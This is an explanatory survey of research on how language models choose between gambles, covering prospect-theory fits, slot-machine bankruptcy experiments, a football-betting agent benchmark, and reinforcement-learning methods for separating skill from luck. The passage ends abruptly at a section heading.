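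Some common choices don't fit expected utility either. Kahneman and Tversky devised a pair of questions that Bini, Cong and colleagues later gave to language models in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026). In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. Most people take the sure $500. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the gamble. Yet both questions are a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000.

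Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, explains this by assuming that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. A common form of the theory gives an amount x the value

v(x) = x^σ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses

When σ is below 1, each further dollar won or lost counts for less. At σ = 0.88, a sure gain of $500 is worth 237 and a 50% chance of $1,000 is worth 218, so the sure gain is better. For losses of the same size, both values are negative, so the gamble is better. The number λ measures loss aversion. At λ = 2, a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain.

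The theory also includes probability weighting, which means treating a probability in a choice as larger or smaller than it is. The usual formula, from the 1992 version of the theory, is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ = 1, every probability counts at its actual value. Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 estimate of γ for gains was 0.61. At that value, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5% (0.0603 / 1.0903 ≈ 0.055), a 50% chance as 42%, and a 99% chance as 91%.

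This helps explain why people buy lottery tickets. A ticket with a 1% chance of $100 has an expected value of $1, but it is worth $5.50 to a buyer who weights the chance at 5.5% and values money in proportion to its amount. Overweighting a small chance of disaster can also make insurance attractive. If γ is above 1, the formula shrinks small probabilities instead.

Weighting each outcome separately can make a gamble seem better than a sure amount larger than any of its prizes. Suppose a gamble has 100 different prizes between $90 and $99, each with a 1% chance. If each chance counts as 5.5%, the gamble is valued at over $500, more than a sure $100. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) explains that the 1992 version avoids such results by applying the formula to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least $95. The two versions agree when a gamble has only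 one prize.

### Odds on a page and a list of past results

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States choices from three pairs of options:

| Option A | Expected value | Option B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | $33.00 | 34% chance of $96 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $4,000 | $3,500 for certain | $3,500 |
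| 10% chance of $7 | $0.70 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.80 |

The researchers also presented each pair as losses, where the better option on average is the one with the smaller expected loss. For the models, they swapped the order of the options and asked for a choice alone, a choice with a one-sentence explanation, or a choice with a short mathematical explanation. They then compared how often each model picked each option, across all these versions, with the choices of people and of an imaginary player who always maximises expected value.

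The seven commercial models, all from 2025, fell into two groups. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-value maximiser. The models that the researchers class as conversational (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5 with it. Models within a group had correlations above 0.8 with one another, even when they came from different companies.

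No commercial model's choices closely matched people's. The highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the reasoning models resembled people less than the conversational models did. The conversational models' choices also shifted easily with the order of the options and with whether outcomes were described as gains or losses. People's choices shifted much less, so a model that departs from expected value isn't necessarily making the mistakes people make.

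People's correlation with the expected-value maximiser was only 0.14. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the pairs of options they chose, which highlight the ways people depart from expected value. A broader set of pairs would probably have narrowed the gap between people and the reasoning models.

In other versions of the questions, the models and people saw a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option instead of the odds. A 70% chance of $100 might appear as 15 payoffs of $100 and five of $0. The researchers call the resulting change in behaviour the description-history gap. It is related to the description–experience gap in people, who often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them.

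When given a list, every commercial model chose less like an expected-value maximiser and more like people. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed only a little and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, but the conversational models changed a great deal. People, by contrast, came closer to maximising expected value when given a list. That fits Schulze and Hertwig's card experiment, in which seeing individual cases helped people reason about probability.

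Unlucky samples can't account for the large shift in the conversational models. An option with a 10% chance of $7 never pays anything in 12% of 20-payoff histories, and a sensible player who saw one of those lists would avoid the option. But GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 saw the same kinds of list and stayed close to the maximiser. The lists weren't too long for the conversational models either, since many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20. The shift more likely happens because a player has to count and average a list before comparing the options, and conversational models often answer without doing so in writing.

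### Is it the mathematics?

Ge and colleagues think that training in mathematical reasoning separates the two groups. Their best evidence comes from open models with two versions. The ordinary version of Qwen 2.5 7B belonged to the conversational group and its mathematical version to the reasoning group. The same split appeared in the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3 30B and OLMo 3 7B. Size mattered less, although larger models tended to be closer than smaller ones to both the maximiser and people. The open reasoning models still had a large description-history gap, so the training didn't make their choices equally robust in both formats.

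These comparisons change both the training and the written steps. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of the written steps by testing whether models' preferences were consistent, for example whether a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Models consistently did better on these tests when they wrote out their reasoning first. This suggests that much of the difference arises while the model is answering, though the training may be what makes the written steps useful.

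In Ge and colleagues' experiment, most models chose more like the maximiser when asked for a one-sentence explanation than when asked only for a choice. Asking for a mathematical explanation instead often undid part of this shift. The researchers suggest that models without mathematical training may write more without calculating any better.

OLMo 3's developers also released versions from different stages of training. Later training on preferences and rewards had no systematic effect, so Ge and colleagues suspect that the earlier stage, when the model learns from example answers, is what matters. However, the ordinary OLMo 3 7B started as a copy of the reasoning version from that stage, and its choices became less consistent after it learned from conversational examples. So mathematical training may add a tendency to maximise expected value, and conversational training may also remove it.

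### Why the story matters when the odds are equal

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) reports patterns from prospect theory in both reasoning and conversational models. The experiment tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4, with and without written reasoning. These models are slightly older than the ones Ge and colleagues used. Each scenario offered a safe option, a moderate gamble, and a long shot, all with the same expected value, and described the situation as either an opportunity or a threat. For example, a coach in a championship game could choose between half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, and a 25% chance of two points.

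Prospect theory predicts more gambling under threat. The models' choices fitted this prediction in some scenarios and not in others:

| Scenario | Safe choice when facing a gain | Safe choice when facing a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

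The career scenario reversed the prediction in all five models. When Payne removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same kind of choice in mathematical notation, the pattern disappeared. Payne concludes that models pick up attitudes to risk from the language of each subject, such as the caution of business writing. Framing affected models about as strongly whether or not they worked out the expected values.

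This conflicts with Ge and colleagues' results less than it seems to. Payne's options all had equal expected values, so even a perfect maximiser would have no reason to prefer one, and the wording could determine its choice. In Ge and colleagues' pairs, one option always had a higher expected value. A model could choose the option with the higher expected value when there is one and otherwise be swayed by the wording.

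The two versions of a scenario also differed in more than wording. In the championship game, the team was tied in the version about gains but 15 points behind with two minutes left in the version about losses. A small, certain improvement helps a tied team but is nearly worthless to one about to lose, so a good coach might well play safe in the first case and gamble in the second. Kahneman and Tversky's $1,000 and $2,000 questions are a cleaner test of wording because both lead to the same final amounts. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) also isolates wording, by keeping a choice between a sure amount and a gamble fixed while varying the prompt's tone, its layout of the options and its phrasing of the probabilities.

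Bini and colleagues put the cleaner questions to 12 non-reasoning models released between 2022 and 2024. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the typical human answers all 100 times, choosing the safe option for gains and the gamble for losses. Llama 3 70B chose the safe option for both. The options again had equal expected values. These questions are among the most famous in psychology, so the models may have learned the human answers from their training data. Ge and colleagues wrote new problems to avoid this, as did Payne.

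Bini and colleagues found that newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to six questions about preferences and more correct answers to ten questions about beliefs, including the gambler's fallacy and the conjunction fallacy. This shows that a model can judge the odds correctly and still choose between gambles as people do. The trend towards human preferences comes from models that predate most reasoning training, so it doesn't contradict the later finding that reasoning models maximise expected value.

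The models were also hard to correct. Telling them to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by about 4 percentage points. Adding a summary of prospect theory and telling them to avoid the mistakes it described lowered the share of rational answers to three questions about the theory by about 29 points compared with the investor instruction alone.

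*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on choices between options with equal or unequal expected value. The models' choices largely followed expected value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gambled 83.5% of the time when the gamble was better on average and 10.8% when it was worse. When the two options were equal, most of the models took the sure one. Prospect theory still fitted the choices of eight of the nine models best, partly because it can describe this preference for certainty. Loss aversion was weak, with λ between 0.88 and 1.59, compared with about 2 as often reported for people. A model can therefore mostly maximise expected value even if prospect theory fits its choices best.

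### Do models exaggerate high probabilities?

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all distorted probabilities more than people did, treating high ones as higher and low ones as lower than they were. This seems to contradict the idea that models take probabilities at face value. It is also the opposite of the usual human pattern in prospect theory.

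In one task, a gold coin lies under one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many boxes there are of each colour, guesses the colour that hides the coin, and bets between 5% and 95% of their points. With six red boxes and four blue ones, there is a 60% chance that the coin is under a red box. The models nearly always guessed the more common colour, while the 120 human players often didn't, especially when the numbers of red and blue boxes were close.

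Leaving out a term for favouring one colour, the researchers' equation for a player's chance of guessing red is

r^α / (r^α + (1 − r)^α)

where r is the share of red boxes and α is the distortion. At α = 1, the player guesses red 60% of the time when 60% of the boxes are red, and the equation counts this as no distortion. People's average α was 2.9, which gives 77%. The models' averages ran from 4.3 to 5.0, close to the maximum of 5 that the researchers allowed, and GPT-4o's gives 88%.

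But the best strategy with six red boxes is to guess red every time. That wins 60% of rounds, while the supposedly undistorted player, who guesses red 60% of the time, wins only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. We would therefore expect a high α from a player who understands the odds and acts on them. The equation then reuses the same number as the player's belief about where the coin is, so a player who always guesses red looks almost certain that the coin is in a red box.

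The models' bets don't suggest such certainty. GPT-4o generally bet less than half its points and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically less than 30%, although the equation accounts for this with a separate term for caution. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds. Betting the maximum on the more common colour gives the highest expected score, but doing so repeatedly risks losing almost everything. People bet little when the odds were close and more as the odds improved. Despite the talk of distortion, these results look much like Ge and colleagues', with the reasoning models closest to maximising expected value.

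### What the fitted numbers can show

Ge and colleagues estimated γ from the formula in prospect theory, so their numbers aren't comparable with Li and colleagues' α. They also warn that their own estimates are unreliable. To turn values into choices, they assume that the chance of choosing A is

1 / (1 + e^(−β[u(A) − u(B)]))

where u is an option's weighted value and β is decisiveness, or how strongly the choice depends on the difference in value. If all the outcomes are losses, λ multiplies both options and only the product of β and λ matters. A player with λ = 2 and β = 10 makes exactly the same choices as one with λ = 4 and β = 5, and no amount of data from such questions could tell them apart.

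For this reason the researchers' main equation drops λ and uses one β for gains and another for losses. They also fitted the standard equation, with λ and a single β. Each row below applies the weighting formula to one of their estimates of γ:

| Whose choices | Equation | γ | A 1% chance counts as | A 50% chance counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two values of β | 0.79 | 2.6% | 48% |
| People | Standard | 0.13 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
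| GPT-5.1 | Two values of β | 0.81 | 2.4% | 48% |
| GPT-5.1 | Standard | 1.16 | 0.5% | 49% |

Both equations fit people's choices about equally well, but the standard one implies that people treat a 50% chance as less than 1%, which can't be right. The two equations lead to opposite conclusions about whether GPT-5.1 enlarges or shrinks small probabilities. Even the main equation's estimate for GPT-5.1, 0.81, falls outside its own 95% interval of 1.14 to 1.22.

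This happens because three pairs of options contain very little information about weighting. The formula picks the same option in each pair with either set of estimates for GPT-5.1, or with no distortion at all. No pair includes a chance below 10%, so the figures for a 1% chance are extrapolations. The split between the two groups of models doesn't depend on these numbers, since it is visible in the models' choices.

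A better way to measure probability weighting is to offer the same gamble against many different sure amounts and see where the player switches. A player who values money in proportion to its amount and gives up a 1% chance of $100 for anything over $1 is using the true probability. If the player holds out for $5.50, they are treating the 1% chance as 5.5%. Tak and colleagues used this approach with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from 2025. Its weighting was close to linear, it showed little loss aversion, and it switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble had the higher expected value.

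The older models Bini and colleagues tested didn't weight probabilities the way people do either. Their question was based on two problems. The first offers a choice between a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 and a sure gain of 5, and the second offers the same choice with losses. Most people take the gamble in the first problem and the sure loss in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B never gave that combination of answers in 100 attempts each, even though three of them had matched people perfectly on the $1,000 and $2,000 questions.

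Qwen3-4B still had preferences that expected value doesn't explain. It strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown chance at the same prize, as people often do, but it set lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, which is the reverse of what people do. The prompt also changed how it treated probability. When Tak and colleagues told it to act afraid, it gave little weight to even a high chance of winning and almost never gambled. When they told it to act angry, it took more gambles, including some that paid less on average than the sure amount.

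## What do models do during winning and losing streaks?

Suppose a slot machine pays out 30% of the time, and each payout is three times the bet. Each dollar bet returns an average of 0.3 × $3 = $0.90, so a player loses 10% of every bet in the long run. The chance of losing five rounds in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and after five losses the chance of winning the next round is still 30%. Believing that a win is now due is the gambler's fallacy, and believing that a machine that has just paid out will keep paying is the hot-hand fallacy. Stopping has the highest expected value regardless of what has happened so far.

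The gambles in the previous section were mostly single choices. A slot machine player sees each result before deciding again, so they can chase losses, which means continuing to bet, or betting more, to win back lost money.

### Six models at a slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play this machine. Each game began with $100 and ended when the model stopped or ran out of money. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose bets from $5 to $100. The prompt could include any combination of five additions: an invitation to set a target balance, an instruction to maximise the reward, a hint that there might be a hidden pattern, the size of the payout, and the 30% chance of winning. That made 32 prompts, and each model played 3,200 games.

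| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with chosen bets | Average total of chosen bets per game | Average loss with chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $82 | $7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $128 | $11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $177 | $27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $182 | $17 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $483 | $52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $570 | $60 |

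Most of the average losses are close to 10% of the total bet, so these models were not unusually unlucky. They went bankrupt because of how much and how long they bet. Bankruptcy rates were low with $10 bets partly because losing $100 takes at least ten such rounds, and the models played only two to nine on average. A player who bets the whole $100 has a 70% chance of going bankrupt immediately. When Gemini could choose its bet size, about two-fifths of its bankruptcies came from a single large first bet.

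Lee and colleagues call this play "addiction-like" because it resembles the signs that clinicians look for in gamblers, such as losing control of bet sizes and chasing losses. The label refers only to behaviour and does not imply that a model feels craving or withdrawal.

When the models chose their own bets, the share of their balance that they risked also rose by an average of 58% after one loss and 28% after one win. However, this share can rise after a loss even if the bet stays the same. Someone who bets $30 of $100, loses, and bets $30 again has gone from betting 30% of their balance to 43%, a relative rise of 43%. Lee and colleagues also counted every fall as zero, so bets that varied at random would appear to rise on average. The results show that the models risked a larger share of their money after losing, but not that they usually placed bigger bets.

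### The freedom to change the bet

A model that chooses its own bets can bet more than $10, so the first experiment doesn't show whether the freedom to choose or the larger bets caused the bankruptcies. Lee and colleagues therefore gave both groups the same maximum bet of $10, $30, $50 or $70. One group had to bet the maximum every round, and the other could bet any amount up to it. With all five additions in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash went bankrupt more often when they could choose their bets. The average difference ranged from 7 to 45 percentage points, depending on the maximum.

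Models went bankrupt more often when they could choose their bets, even though they bet less per round. At the $70 maximum, Gemini's fixed bets averaged $64.50 and its chosen bets $47.90. But when it could choose, it played 5.9 rounds per game instead of 2.9 and went bankrupt in 62% of games instead of 20%. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. With none of the five additions to the prompt, the two GPT models never went bankrupt with either fixed or chosen bets, and at two of the four maximums Gemini went bankrupt more often with fixed bets.

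Another experiment gave Llama 3.1 8B a little more freedom at each step:

| Betting rule | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 every round | $68 | 18% | 1.0 | 2% |
| Choose one bet of up to $70 and keep it | $37 | 45% | 1.9 | 5% |
| Choose a new bet of up to $70 each round | $31 | 100% | 15.9 | 85% |
| Choose a new bet of up to $100 each round | $31 | 100% | 15.1 | 80% |

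Bankruptcy jumped from 5% to 85% when the model could change its bet after each round, although its average bet fell slightly. Lee and colleagues conclude that this freedom matters because it lets the model chase its losses. The low rate in the first row may also have a simpler explanation. After losing a $70 bet, a player had $30 left, and the program would have bet all of it on the next round, so stopping was the only way to keep any money. A player who can bet $5 can continue while risking little. This explains less of the second row, because a model that lost $37 still had $63 and could afford another round, yet it stopped more than half the time. In this experiment, the model chased its losses mostly by continuing to play rather than by doubling its bet.

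### Setting a target

In a second game, the models could invest money in one of three gambles or take it back and leave. In the version for the two open models, Llama and Gemma, the gambles offered a 10% chance of nine times the investment, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, or a 50% chance of 1.8 times. All three lose 10% on average, so a preference among them reflects an attitude to risk. Across the six models, inviting them to set a target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while telling them to maximise the reward made almost no difference. With a target, the rate rose from 16% to 50% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 10.6% to 10.9% for Gemma. Letting the models choose how much to invest tended to lengthen the games without sharply raising bankruptcy, so the slot-machine result did not fully carry over.

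Models with a target often raised it during play, in roughly 25% to 37% of games, counting only targets they stated outright. In people, moving the target after getting close to it is a warning sign, because they no longer have a set point at which to stop.

But a target can also make bold bets reasonable. Suppose a player has to turn $100 into $300 on the slot machine. Betting everything once gives a 30% chance of success, while betting $10 at a time gives only about 8%, because each extra round costs 10% of the bet on average. A model that takes more risk after setting a high target may therefore be pursuing that target sensibly, even though setting it was a mistake in a game where players lose money on average.

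### Loss chasing and the gambler's fallacy in the transcripts

Lee and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for phrases associated with gambling. After a loss, five of the six models used words such as "recover" and "win back" more often, by 5 to 18 percentage points, when they chose their own bets. Phrases that suggest the gambler's fallacy, such as "overdue" and "bound to win", became more common in some models and less common in others. Talk of patterns and streaks also varied, and fell by 6 points in Llama, the model that went bankrupt most often. The behaviour therefore fits an attempt to recover losses better than a belief that a win was due.

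This evidence is weak because the search counted words without checking their context. In one example of loss-recovery language, GPT-4.1-mini warned against chasing losses, writing that raising the bet after three losses might be tempting but could use up the money. Claude 3.5 Haiku twice wrote that recent losses suggested "a potential cold streak", which is closer to the hot-hand fallacy than the gambler's fallacy because it implies that the losses will continue. Some prompts also mentioned the number of consecutive losses, which could prompt the models to discuss streaks.

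When the prompt didn't state the chance of winning, it was reasonable to estimate it from the results. A long losing streak would then be evidence that the machine rarely pays, and so another reason to stop.

### What happens inside the models

Llama and Gemma are open models, so the researchers could examine their internal activity. They trained a statistical program to use the activity just before each bet to estimate what share of its balance the model would bet. After they removed the effects of the balance and the number of rounds played, the program explained 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma's slot-machine bets and 11% in Llama's. The estimates were better than chance but not accurate enough to predict individual bets well.

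A signal that predicts a bet doesn't necessarily cause it. When Lee and colleagues strengthened the pattern of activity that their program used to predict bets, the bets didn't change. They then built a second pattern by comparing rounds with unusually large bets to rounds with unusually small ones. Adding this pattern raised the bets, and removing it lowered the share of the balance that the models bet by 3.7 percentage points in Gemma and 5.2 in Llama. Random changes of the same size had less effect.

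So both models have internal activity that influences how much they bet. This doesn't show that they want to gamble or believe that a win is due. We would expect a pattern taken from large bets to produce larger bets, whatever the reason for them, and the researchers chose the layers of the network where the pattern had the strongest effect. In Gemma, patterns from one game changed behaviour as predicted in seven of ten tests, but the researchers had set a standard of eight beforehand.

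*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) found a similar gap between prediction and control. It tested models for the realization effect, people's tendency to take more risk after a loss that is still only on paper and less after one they have settled. Answers from 25 models, analysed together, didn't follow this pattern. The models bet more after large settled losses than after small ones, the opposite of what people do. Inside one small model, Gemma 3 4B, a signal distinguished settled results from open ones in about nine out of ten new pairs of prompts. But strengthening or weakening that signal left the typical bet unchanged, which suggests that a model can register that a loss is final without using that information to decide what to bet.

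### Knowing the odds and being told to stop

Some of the slot-machine prompts stated both the payout and the chance of winning, enough to calculate the 10% average loss. Llama still went bankrupt in 79% of the games in which it had this information and chose its own bets. The information may have helped a little, since among prompts with the same number of additions, bankruptcy was about 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the prompt included both facts.

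Stating the conclusion helped more. Lee and colleagues told five models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once maximises expected value. The average difference in bankruptcy rates between chosen and fixed bets fell from 22.0 to 8.2 percentage points. With chosen bets, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2%, Gemma's from 15% to zero and Llama's from 82% to 47%. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the instruction. Gemini and Gemma seem to have needed the conclusion stated explicitly, but Llama often kept playing even after being told that stopping was best.

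General advice about bias may not work as well. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on problems involving base rates, irrelevant numbers, money already spent and a preference for leaving things as they are. The models were 4.4% less accurate when prompts warned against mental shortcuts than when prompts encouraged them. Reluctance to write off money already spent is related to loss chasing, but these problems did not test the gambler's fallacy directly.

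### Direct questions and repeated choices

Models do better when asked about the gambler's fallacy. Bini and colleagues included it among ten questions about beliefs that they put to older models. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly correct answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash also did so for only five, which suggests that some of the slot-machine results may reflect the choice of small models. Nobody ran both tests on the same models, so it isn't clear how often a model that answers the question correctly would still chase its losses.

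Bini and colleagues also showed some models a chart of a random series and asked them to forecast its next values. Forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overstated how long high or low values would persist, while the larger models came close to the true persistence. Overestimating persistence resembles the hot-hand fallacy, but successive values in these series could be related, so expecting some persistence was often correct.

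In Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people chose between two options 100 times. They didn't know the odds, but after each round they saw what both options paid. In one task, option A always paid nothing. Option B paid 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points. People chose B in 71% of rounds and the models in 74% to 90%, depending on the model and how it received its past results. People and models both acted as if they underweighted the rare loss.

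Across four such tasks, the models chose the option that had paid more in the previous round 78% to 91% of the time, compared with 67% for people. After option B lost 10 points, the models usually avoided it for one round and then returned to it. People were most willing to choose B three rounds after the loss, then became more cautious for roughly another ten rounds, as if a second loss were becoming due. Horowitz and Plonsky think people were looking for patterns in the results. People's behaviour resembles the gambler's fallacy, which the models showed no sign of.

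The models' behaviour was closer to the hot-hand fallacy, since they acted as if the last winner would win again. Yet GPT-3.5 switched too often between heads and tails when it wrote sequences of coin flips. Models may not have one general belief about streaks that applies both when they produce random results and when they respond to them. The models in the repeated-choice experiment also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not work out the averages in writing.

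*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) included a slot machine whose chance of winning started at 40% and rose by 5 percentage points with each loss, up to 80%. GPT-4.1 could not reliably tell this machine from one with a fixed 35% chance of winning. On average, it rated their fairness 55 and 54 out of 100, and when it played as a poor person, its estimates of risk barely changed over up to 50 rounds. A model that avoids the gambler's fallacy by ignoring streaks will also miss the unusual cases in which streaks matter.

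In the same experiment, GPT-4.1 played an average of 37.4 rounds as a poor person and 1.1 as a rich one. Dubedy relates this to prospect theory, but the prompt told the poor character to take calculated risks and the rich one to avoid unnecessary risk, so the model may just have followed its instructions.

### Stronger models and longer games

The six models in the main slot-machine experiment are small or from older generations, and no one seems to have published a version with the leading models of 2026. The closest test is *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), in which five models from early 2026 bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models worked as agents that could analyse past matches, write prediction programs and change their approach during the season. Each model went through the season five times.

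The test takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet when the aim is to make money grow as fast as possible in the long run:

share of money to bet = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Here, p is the chance of winning and r is the profit on each pound bet. A 55% chance of doubling the bet gives (0.55 − 0.45) / 1 = 10%. The slot machine gives (2 × 0.3 − 0.7) / 2 = −5%, so the recommended bet is zero. The formula doesn't include losing streaks, so they matter only if they change the estimate of p.

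All five models lost money on average:

| Model | Average return | Bankrupt in any of five seasons? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | No |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | Yes |

The two best models sometimes bet less after losing. In one season, Claude Opus 4.6 responded to a series of losses by cutting its bets from 25% of the Kelly amount to 15%. In another, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the bookmakers and bet pennies for the rest of the season. It couldn't stop entirely because the rules required at least one bet on every match day. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) found similar behavior in a business exercise, where models reduced investment in failing divisions, whereas people often increase it.

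Football betting differs from a slot machine because the results contain information about the bettor's skill. Repeated losses can mean that a prediction program is bad, so betting less after them is sensible and isn't evidence about either fallacy. The poor returns don't prove that models chased losses, since their predictions were generally worse than the bookmakers' odds, which included a margin of about 5%.

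Some of the worst losses came when models failed to act on a correct plan. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion, but in nine of the 25 seasons the agent used no principled rule to set its bets. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for calculating bets but never used it. In one season it accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton.

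## Can a learning system tell a lucky result from a good decision?

An agent that loses a football bet may have made a mistake or just been unlucky, and the loss alone doesn't show which. The same problem arises whenever an AI system learns from its results. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train such systems, the system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that came before high rewards. If it can't separate luck from skill, it will repeat lucky mistakes and abandon good decisions that were unlucky.

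The return is the total reward from one run of a task. Many methods count later rewards for a little less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here, r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The system has to work out how much each action contributed to the return, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. The simplest methods credit every action with all the rewards that come after it.

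*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with Alice, a girl learning to play football with children she has never met. Alice plays badly, but her teammate Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. A simple learning method would make Alice more likely to repeat everything she did in the game, including her mistakes.

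This method is still correct on average. Over many games with different teammates, the effects of strong and weak teammates cancel out, so good moves come before wins more often than mistakes do. But that can take a very large number of games, and more when each action has little effect on the result.

### Value, advantage and baseline

The value of a situation, V, is the average return that a system gets from that point on if it keeps choosing as it usually does. The advantage of an action is the difference between the average return after taking that action, Q, and the value of the situation:

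A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where s is the situation and a is the action.

Suppose a system must choose between a safe option that gives a reward of 6 and a gamble that gives 10 or 0 with equal chance. It currently picks each option half the time. The gamble averages 5, so the value of the situation is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5. The advantage is +0.5 for the safe option and −0.5 for the gamble, so the system should learn to choose the safe option.

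A baseline is a number that a learning method subtracts from the return before it assigns credit, and the usual choice is the value. With a baseline of 5.5, a winning gamble gets a credit of +4.5 and a losing one gets −5.5. These average −0.5, which is the gamble's true advantage, but chance moves each credit 5 points away from that average, ten times the size of the advantage the system has to learn.

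After ten gambles, there is a 17% chance that they have averaged more than 6, which would make gambling look better than playing safe. After 100 gambles, the chance is about 2%. This is a problem for an agent that tries something only a few times, but not in a simulated game that a computer can play millions of times.

### Splitting a return into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, remove more of the randomness by treating chance as the work of an imaginary second player, which they call nature. The system chooses an action, then nature chooses what happens next. Nature's contribution at each step is

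B = V(s′) − average V(s′)

where s′ is the situation that follows, and the average covers everything that could have followed the same action. B is positive when things turn out better than they usually do after that action. The whole return is then

G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ (A + γB)

In words, the return equals the average return from the starting situation plus the effects of the system's own actions (skill) and of chance (luck). With no discounting, the example works out as follows:

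| What happened | Return | Average return | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 6 | 5.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Gamble, won | 10 | 5.5 | −0.5 | +5 |
| Gamble, lost | 0 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −5 |

The winning gamble and the losing one have the same skill score because they were the same decision. A system that learned from these scores would treat a win and a loss as equal evidence against gambling. It would also judge Attie-Picker's two drunk drivers alike.

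This definition of luck is close to the one McKinnon applies to the basketball player who beats a long-run average. It also fits the lack-of-control account, because it counts as luck only what the system didn't choose. Unlike Rescher's formula, it gives bad luck a negative score.

"Skill" here means only how an action compares with what the system usually does, so an action's score changes as the system learns. Once the system always plays safe, the value of the situation rises to 6, and playing safe scores 0 instead of +0.5 even though it is still the right choice.

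Separating skill from luck also requires a good estimate of the odds. If a system wrongly believes the gamble wins 70% of the time, it estimates the gamble's average payoff at 7 and the value of the situation at 6.5. It then divides the winning return of 10 into 6.5 expected, 0.5 skill and 3 luck, and concludes that gambling was a good decision. The system may have to estimate the odds from the same noisy results it is evaluating.

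Pan and Schölkopf's system learns the odds by training a second network to predict what might happen next. They tested it on five simplified Atari games. In games with no random events, correcting for luck made no difference, as expected. In games with random events, the version that corrected for both luck and the effects of the system's own actions did best, followed by the version that corrected only for its actions, and then the version with neither correction. The second network takes extra computing time and has its own settings to adjust. The games are also far simpler than the tasks that agents now do.

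### Copying the best runs

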